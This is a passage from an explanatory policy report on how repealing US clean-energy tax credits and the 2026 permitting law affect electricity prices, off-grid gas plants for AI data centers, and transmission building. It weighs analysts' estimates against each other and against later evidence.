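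The disagreement over clean power capacity is harder to explain. Bermel's comparison removes the pollution rules as well as the credits, which should make her losses larger than Rhodium's, yet they are about half as large. One likely reason is that Energy Innovation's model caps how much the country can build each year, with or without the credits. If permits and grid connections hold construction to that cap, a bigger subsidy cannot increase it. She also pointed to the competitiveness of wind and solar, and to the many projects that had qualified for credits before the deadline.

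The cap seems realistic. Bermel noted Jenkins's earlier estimate that 80% of the IRA's emissions benefits depended on building transmission faster, and construction has since slowed. She also cited a review by John Bistline and colleagues, which found that later models projected smaller benefits from the IRA than earlier ones. So the first estimates of what repeal would destroy were probably too high.

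Bermel found that repeal would put solar about two and a half years behind its earlier path, and she concluded that the credits were not worth restoring. That delay may be modest for the climate, but it is long for AI companies, which expect to build a gigawatt-scale data center in about three years. Her model also leaves out Trump's obstruction of wind and solar, so the real losses could be larger than she estimated.

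The damage varies by technology. Analysts told Scientific American during the House debate that solar was best placed to cope, while batteries were vulnerable to tariffs on China and wind looked worst off. Bermel likewise found that onshore wind was the only technology to lose more than half of its expected growth. Her model shows no new nuclear or geothermal plants over the decade, even with their credits intact. She thinks that projection is too pessimistic, and pointed to $17.5 billion in federal loans for nuclear power.

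Bermel's results support Meyer's point that gas plants would be hard to add quickly. Fossil fuel capacity ends up only 4% higher after repeal, but those plants generate 19% more electricity on average. So data centers could still get power, mostly from existing plants running more, but there would be more pollution and less spare capacity when demand peaks.

### Have prices risen as he predicted?

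Jenkins estimated in May 2025 that full repeal would raise the average household's annual energy costs by $110 to $180 in 2030 and by $275 to $400 in 2035. Meyer described REPEAT's later figure for the final law, $165 a year, as an increase in electricity bills, but it almost certainly covers gasoline and other fuels too, as the May estimates did.

Rhodium expects the law to raise household energy bills by $78 to $192 in 2035. Half to two thirds of that increase comes from transport, mainly because people will own fewer electric cars and buy more gasoline. Rhodium expects household electricity rates to rise by only 2% to 4%. The University of Houston's *Energy Affordability in the United States* puts the average household's electricity bill at $178 a month, so a 4% increase would add about $85 a year.

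Prices were already rising for other reasons. The grid operator PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. In July 2024 the price for most of its region jumped from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. It reached $329 in July 2025 and $333 that December, the maximum the rules allowed each time. A plant offering 1,000 megawatts earns about $11 million a year at $29 and $120 million at $329, and customers pay for it.

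In *Why We're Worried About Electricity Prices*, Jenkins and Meyer treated a recent PJM auction as a sign of what was coming. The auctions support their warning that supply was getting tight, but the biggest price jump came a year before Trump signed OBBBA, so repeal cannot have caused it.

Meyer launched Heatmap's Electricity Price Hub in April 2026 with Brian Deese, who had directed Biden's National Economic Council and is now at MIT. Meyer explained in *A New Look at Why Electricity Prices Have Gone Up* that its data split bills into generation, transmission and local distribution, which makes them useful here. Having fewer solar farms should mainly raise generation charges, while storm repairs raise the other two. Heatmap's *How Extreme Weather Shows Up on Your Electricity Bill* used the data to show that utilities in at least 18 states were charging customers for disasters.

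Research at the University of Houston found that the cost of delivering electricity has pushed bills up more than the cost of gas burned in power plants. Fuel matters too, and Deese and Meyer (2026), in *What Americans Really Pay for Electricity*, noted that the war with Iran was causing a wider energy shock just as they launched the hub. Electricity prices rose in 43 states between 2024 and 2025, according to a guest interviewed by Loveless in *Doug Arent and Robin Millican on What's Really Driving Electricity Prices*. The causes vary by place, and Millican called the problem "decidedly regional" in the same interview.

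Data centers can raise or lower electricity rates. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, at an average of 10 cents each. A data center then buys another 2 billion. If serving it adds $100 million in costs, the average falls to about 9.2 cents, because the cost of the existing grid is spread over more kilowatt-hours. If serving it adds $300 million, the average rises to about 10.8 cents.

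Long Lam and Natalie Northrup of the Brattle Group, a consultancy, estimated that a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by up to 6% or raise them by up to 9%, depending mostly on things regulators control. They discussed their report with Roberts (2026) in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. In some places, a badly handled data center could add more to bills than Rhodium expects repeal to add nationally.

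Most of the effect of repeal should come later, because developers are still finishing projects that qualified for the credits. Electricity bills rose in 2025 and 2026, but bills from those years are weak evidence for or against Meyer's forecast. The generation part of bills around 2030 will be a better test, though data centers and fuel prices will affect it too.

Meyer expected rising bills to give Democrats a simple political story and pressure them to restore the credits. In the November 2026 midterms, congressional seats were more likely to flip in states where bills had risen fastest, according to Heatmap's *Where Rising Electricity Prices Showed Up in the Blue Wave* (2026). That does not prove that bills changed votes. Restoring the credits is again a possibility, as Heatmap's *How the Blue Tsunami Strengthened the Permitting Bill* (2026) discussed, but Meyer had warned in 2025 that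 adding wind and solar "will not on its own lower people's electricity bills".

### The Republican case for repeal

Republicans argued that the credits were expensive and unnecessary and made the grid less reliable. Trump also dislikes how solar panels look, and called them "ugly as hell" in a Fox News interview, according to Axios' *Trump's clean-energy grenade rattles high-tech industries* (2025).

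Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the Ways and Means draft's cuts to energy credits would raise $515 billion over ten years, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. About $306 billion of that would come from credits the draft would end immediately, such as those for electric cars, home efficiency and hydrogen. Jenkins compared the $515 billion with the roughly $4.5 trillion cost of making the Republicans' tax cuts permanent. Meyer added that the larger deficit would keep interest rates high, making every new power plant more expensive to finance.

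Free-market critics wanted Congress to end the subsidies faster. Michel objected in *House Tax Bill Doesn't Kill Green New Deal Subsidies Fast Enough* that the IRA's subsidies had no caps or end dates, and that slow phaseouts would give companies time to lobby for extensions. Meyer asked Jenkins why the government should subsidize wind and solar if they were already winning. Jenkins replied that they beat gas without subsidies only in some parts of the country. He accepted that Congress could reduce the credits gradually, but said ending them suddenly would ruin projects that developers had planned around them.

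Bermel's findings give the critics some support, since taxpayers would have paid for many plants that developers were going to build anyway. But her 74% figure overstates how many, because batteries still get credits under OBBBA, as do wind and solar projects that met the deadline.

The reliability argument also has some merit. The House Budget Committee's *The Real Risk to the Electric Grid* (2025) warned that relying on green subsidies could lead to prolonged blackouts. Bermel agrees that wind and solar cannot do everything gas plants do, and says that a grid with more wind and solar sometimes needs more gas capacity as backup. But ending the credits did nothing to increase the supply of gas turbines, and manufacturers had already sold years of future production. Congress could have paid more for power that is available on demand while phasing out support for wind and solar slowly enough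 for other plants to take their place.

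## Can permitting reform and charges on data centers reconcile AI growth with clean power?

Permitting reform and charges on data centers can help, but the new federal law that combines them still lets developers choose gas. Portuondo (2026) reports in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* that Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 3, 2026. The law should make power lines and gas pipelines easier to build, and it directs regulators to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. By then, many developers had stopped waiting for grid connections and were building their own gas plants.

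### Why developers turned to on-site gas

Large gas turbines were scarce in early 2025, so people thought only renewables could get a data center running quickly, Meyer recalled a year later. According to Meyer, Elon Musk's xAI then showed that a developer could still find turbines if it didn't care about polluting a city neighborhood. Other developers bought piston engines and small turbines adapted from jet engines, which waste more fuel than a large plant but arrive sooner.

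Freed told Meyer in a February 2026 Heatmap News interview that almost all of these plants are a "bridge to grid". They power the data center until its grid connection is ready, which might take five to seven years. In the projects he knew, developers were installing enough gas to cover all the expected demand.

Developers need very reliable power, so they rarely add solar or wind. A data center with power 99% of the time would be without it for about 88 hours a year, compared with about five minutes at 99.999%. An off-grid site has no other power plants to fall back on, so developers pair gas with batteries. Freed said developers mostly see renewables as one more complication in an already difficult design.

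The climate effect depends heavily on what happens when the grid connection arrives. Freed said some owners will truck their generators to the next project, while others will sell power to the grid or keep the plant as a backup that runs 20 or 30 hours a year. A backup plant burns less than 1% of the fuel it would use running constantly. If the connection never comes, the data center will keep relying on its generators.

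Daniel Palken of the philanthropy Arnold Ventures gave Meyer another reason to prefer the grid, which Meyer shared in his Heatmap News newsletter. Palken said off-grid plants turn about 20% of their fuel's energy into electricity, while the main gas plants on the grid manage 60%. By those figures, a data center would burn three times as much gas off the grid as on it, even if the grid had no clean power. His 20% looks too low for new equipment, since modern gas engines and jet-derived turbines usually reach 35% to 45%. An off-grid data center would still burn much more gas, but probably closer to 50% more.

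Developers have announced far more of these plants than they have built. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), which Meyer wrote with his colleague Jael Holzman, put the announced total at more than 150 gigawatts in November. Of that, about 5 gigawatts were operating and another 16 were under construction. Meyer said in Heatmap News' *How to Understand America's Gigantic Natural Gas Buildout* (2026) that Amazon is backing a 7.6-gigawatt gas plant in Texas that would be the largest power plant of any kind in the country.

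Freed thinks perhaps 10% of proposed data centers will become complete campuses, so the 150 gigawatts is a poor forecast. But the 21 gigawatts running or under construction is more than twice the planned capacity of all the Stargate sites. Much of it may never appear in grid statistics, because private off-grid plants don't report to grid operators. Meyer pointed out to Freed that renewables can therefore make up 90% or more of new grid capacity while data centers burn more and more gas.

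Former Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm was less sure that gas would win. Meyer interviewed her and Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, in the summer of 2026. In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's transcript, *Ranking Member Heinrich and Energy Secretary Granholm Interview with Heatmap News* (2026), she argued that gas plants and pipelines take years while solar and batteries can take months. That is a good argument about large gas plants, but developers had already avoided those delays by using small generators. Heinrich warned that using gas on the scale some companies propose would also raise gas prices for homes and factories.

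### An auction and a pledge

The administration first tried to make technology companies pay for power without a new law. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged the grid operator PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants. Winners would get 15-year contracts, and data centers would bear the cost.

PJM's regular auctions pay a plant for only one future year at a time. Suppose a 1-gigawatt gas plant costs $2.5 billion. At PJM's record price, it would earn about $120 million for that year, or 5% of its cost. A fifteen-year contract at that price would bring in $1.8 billion, not counting electricity sales, and a bank could lend against it. But the president could only urge PJM to hold an auction for such contracts, and they would not speed up turbine deliveries.

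In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to build or buy the new power generation their data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades. Meyer told Granholm that the pledge covered much of what she wanted, "but without emphasizing clean as much or at all". The pledge is also voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment.

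### Power lines

BAAJA requires utilities and grid operators to plan and build a much larger transmission network. Lines that cross state borders are the hardest to build, because one state can hold up a line that mostly benefits others. SunZia, which carries wind power out of New Mexico, took about 18 years. The law strengthens FERC's power to approve such lines when states do not. The federal government could already bypass states to approve interstate gas pipelines, and its power to do so is still stronger than it is for transmission lines.

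Pete Wyckoff, a former Minnesota energy official now at the climate group Evergreen Action, told Meyer that electricity prices often differ across the boundary between two Midwestern power markets. More power lines would let customers on the expensive side buy from the cheaper side. They would also help clean power, wind most of all. Meyer cited his former co-host Jenkins, who says the best wind sites are about ten times as good as the worst, compared with about twice as good for solar. Bermel expected wind to lose the most from the repeal of the tax credits.

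Even opponents of BAAJA liked its transmission provisions. Earthjustice president Abigail Dillen told Meyer on Heatmap News' podcast that they were the first well-designed transmission package to pass either house of Congress. But lines take years to plan and build, so those started under the new law will do little for a data center that needs power in 2028.

### Charges on data centers

BAAJA makes data center developers pay for grid upgrades upfront, so that other customers don't have to pay if a project fails. States and utilities can set stricter rules, or auction spare grid capacity that now goes to whoever is first in line. Data centers must also report their energy use to the federal government. Meyer and Holzman called these the toughest federal electricity rules ever imposed on one type of customer. For about 48 hours in the Senate, people feared that a late amendment would weaken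 the main rule, according to Heatmap News' *The Freakout Over the Data Center Loophole That Wasn't*.

Meyer and Holzman also wrote, too broadly, that until the bill passed, it was "actually illegal under federal law" for technology companies to shield other customers from higher bills. The Federal Power Act bans "undue" preferences and unreasonable differences in rates for interstate transmission and wholesale power. Regulators often treat a new high-voltage line as a benefit to the whole network and spread its cost across all the network's users. A utility that charged one data center the full cost of such a line risked breaking the law.

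But the Act allows differences that reflect real costs, and states set retail rates. In 2025, Ohio regulators made new data centers in one utility's territory pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. So companies could already cover much of their cost to the grid. The legal obstacle was to fully protecting other customers, who would still share transmission costs. Heatmap News' *The Senate Permitting Deal Contains a Data Center Double Tap* (2026) fits this narrower reading because it describes the bill as permission to "discriminate" against data centers.

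Customers won't see the benefit immediately. Dillen supported the charges but noted that FERC still has to write rules and states have to act on them.

Rhodium Group estimated that the charges could double data centers' energy costs and raise the total cost of a project by 10%. If no other costs change, energy now makes up about 10% of the total, since doubling it adds 10%.

That share is plausible. A 1-gigawatt data center that costs $50 billion to build and uses $700 million of electricity a year would spend $5.6 billion on electricity over eight years, about 10% of the combined cost of construction and electricity.

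Delay costs much more than the extra energy charges. If investors expect a 10% annual return on that $50 billion, each year of waiting costs them $5 billion, as much as seven years of the charges. So the charges should protect households without stopping many data centers. But they also make grid power less attractive relative to on-site gas, because sites that stay off the grid don't pay them. Meyer and Holzman hope that faster connections will outweigh the higher price. Given the cost of delay, that would probably work, but only where the grid becomes the faster option.

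### Pipelines

The Clean Water Act lets a state block a pipeline that would harm its rivers or wetlands, and some Democratic governors have used that power against gas projects. BAAJA narrows that power and extends some permits from five years to ten. Dillen said BAAJA also exempts expansions of existing pipelines from environmental review and creates a general permit for filling as much as two acres of wetland. She called the result a "very significant speed to gas".

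Pipeline companies expect to benefit. Executives at Williams Companies have boasted that their existing lines can serve major data center hubs. Alan Armstrong, the company's former chief executive, is now a Republican senator and championed the bill.

Meyer replied that gas pipelines could already get built, so the changes for power lines matter more. He is probably right about the long run, but Dillen has the better argument about the next few years, because adding compressors to an existing pipeline is much quicker than building a power line across three states.

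Heatmap News' *New Modeling Finds Permitting Bill Would Likely Cut Emissions* (2026) reported Rhodium's finding that BAAJA would probably reduce emissions, and would not raise them even in the worst case. That is good evidence against the claim that the law would mainly benefit the gas industry. But such modeling depends on the assumption that agencies will let developers build the clean projects the law makes possible.

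### Environmental review and permits that last

The rest of BAAJA applies to almost any large project that needs federal approval, including wind farms, factories, mines and data centers. It narrows environmental reviews under NEPA and shortens the time opponents have to sue, previously up to six years. Dillen said courts also can no longer halt a project over a faulty NEPA review. They can send the review back to the agency, but construction continues in the meantime.

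Meyer thinks environmental review has held back clean energy. On the day Trump signed the bill, he wrote for Heatmap News that well-funded offshore wind projects had been stuck in permitting under Biden until Trump could kill them, though state and local rules caused many of the worst delays. He told Dillen that laws like NEPA slow down only Democrats, because Republican presidents will push ahead anyway.

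Dillen thought his argument about NEPA was out of date. Congress had already set deadlines for reviews, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies about what a review must cover. "You already won on NEPA," she said. In her view, the law now removes a remedy that courts rarely grant, and only in the worst cases.

Dillen's main objection was to "project certainty", a set of provisions that make it harder for a president to cancel permits a predecessor issued. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped write the bill, wanted to stop any future president from doing to an industry what Trump had done to wind. Dillen cited a mine near the Boundary Waters, a wilderness in Minnesota. If Trump approved the mine and the next president tried to stop it, the developer could sue, perhaps for the value of the whole project.

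Meyer said an opponent of offshore wind could make the same complaint about a wind farm. He also said that an exception letting agencies act under "any applicable law" should cover permits issued illegally. Dillen answered that courts might apply the exception only where the law requires the government to act.

Neither of them can know how judges will rule. Timing favors Dillen's side, though, because the first permits to get this protection will come from an administration that favors gas and obstructs wind. John Podesta, a former climate adviser to Biden, had a similar fear of what Trump might do with the deal, which he said gave Trump "a loaded howitzer" (Heatmap News, *John Podesta Says Permitting Deal Hands Trump 'a Loaded Howitzer'*, 2026).

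### Does the backlash threaten clean energy?

Environmental groups split over the bill. Evergreen Action backed it for its power line provisions, as did the AFL-CIO and the electricians' union, while Earthjustice, the Wilderness Society and Al Gore opposed it. Within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers, according to a leaked transcript of one of their calls. Lavelle (2026), in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*, reported that opponents feared the bill would speed up the data center boom, even though it would make AI companies pay their grid costs.

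Meyer and Holzman argued that the backlash against data centers, whatever its merits, threatens the country's ability to cut emissions. Some activists and progressive politicians had wanted to drop the bill's transmission section because data centers use electricity. But electric cars, heat pumps and distant wind farms need the same lines. Meyer told Dillen that if the bill failed, a transmission bill in the next Congress would quickly fail too, because critics would call it a giveaway to big technology companies.

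Dillen said she had heard no Senate Democrat object to the bill because of its transmission section. The resistance she had seen came from Republicans such as Josh Hawley. She worried about a different backlash, in which voters come to associate clean energy with a law that weakens protections for water, wildlife and tribal lands.

The votes in Congress fit her account better than Meyer's. The transmission section survived, and the Republican Chip Roy was among those who tried to weaken it in the House. Meyer's warning may prove more accurate locally, where farmers are likely to raise data centers as an objection when a developer wants to run a line across their land.

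### Towns can still refuse

Heatmap's project data show that most canceled data centers fail because a town, county or state refuses a permit. Federal permits are a much smaller obstacle. In 2026 developers dropped more than 100 projects, worth over $260 billion, after significant local opposition. BAAJA does not change local zoning or stop towns from banning data centers.

These figures probably overstate the role of local refusals somewhat. As Freed pointed out, a noisy town meeting is easier to track than a project quietly dropped for lack of money or a grid connection. A project canceled after protests may also have had other problems. Still, opposition is widespread. Heatmap's October poll found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

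Granholm sees it as a bargaining tool. She would let a data center into a state only if it pays its own costs, brings clean power, commits for the long term, uses water responsibly, cuts its demand when the grid is strained, and signs a community benefits agreement. Meyer asked whether developers would go to Texas instead. She replied that there were more than 100 local moratoria across red and blue states, so communities everywhere had leverage.

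Freed's account suggests that the places still willing to accept data centers tend to have plenty of gas. He expects gas-powered projects to cluster in thinly populated areas with pipelines, such as West Texas and Wyoming. If so, each refusal near a city could push another data center toward on-site gas. Freed doubts that adding solar panels would win over many opponents.

### After the election

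The House passed BAAJA 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor, Heatmap News reported. If those Democrats had voted no, the bill would have failed 203 to 222. Geman (2026) wrote in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that the fight "deeply divided Democrats".

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, according to WilmerHale's November 2026 article "The 2026 Midterms and AI". Dillen had hoped the new Congress would negotiate a better deal. That Congress can change the law only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. It can hold hearings on how his agencies apply the law, but those agencies will issue the permits for the next two years.

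Meyer expects more bipartisan energy laws like this one, because voters chose candidates who promised cheaper power. Worland (2026) writes in *The Permitting Bill's Real Climate Test Starts Now* that the law's effect on the climate will depend on which projects get built. Whitehouse had said he could not support a deal unless Trump released the wind projects his administration was holding up. When Dillen spoke to Meyer a week before the vote, Trump still had not released them.
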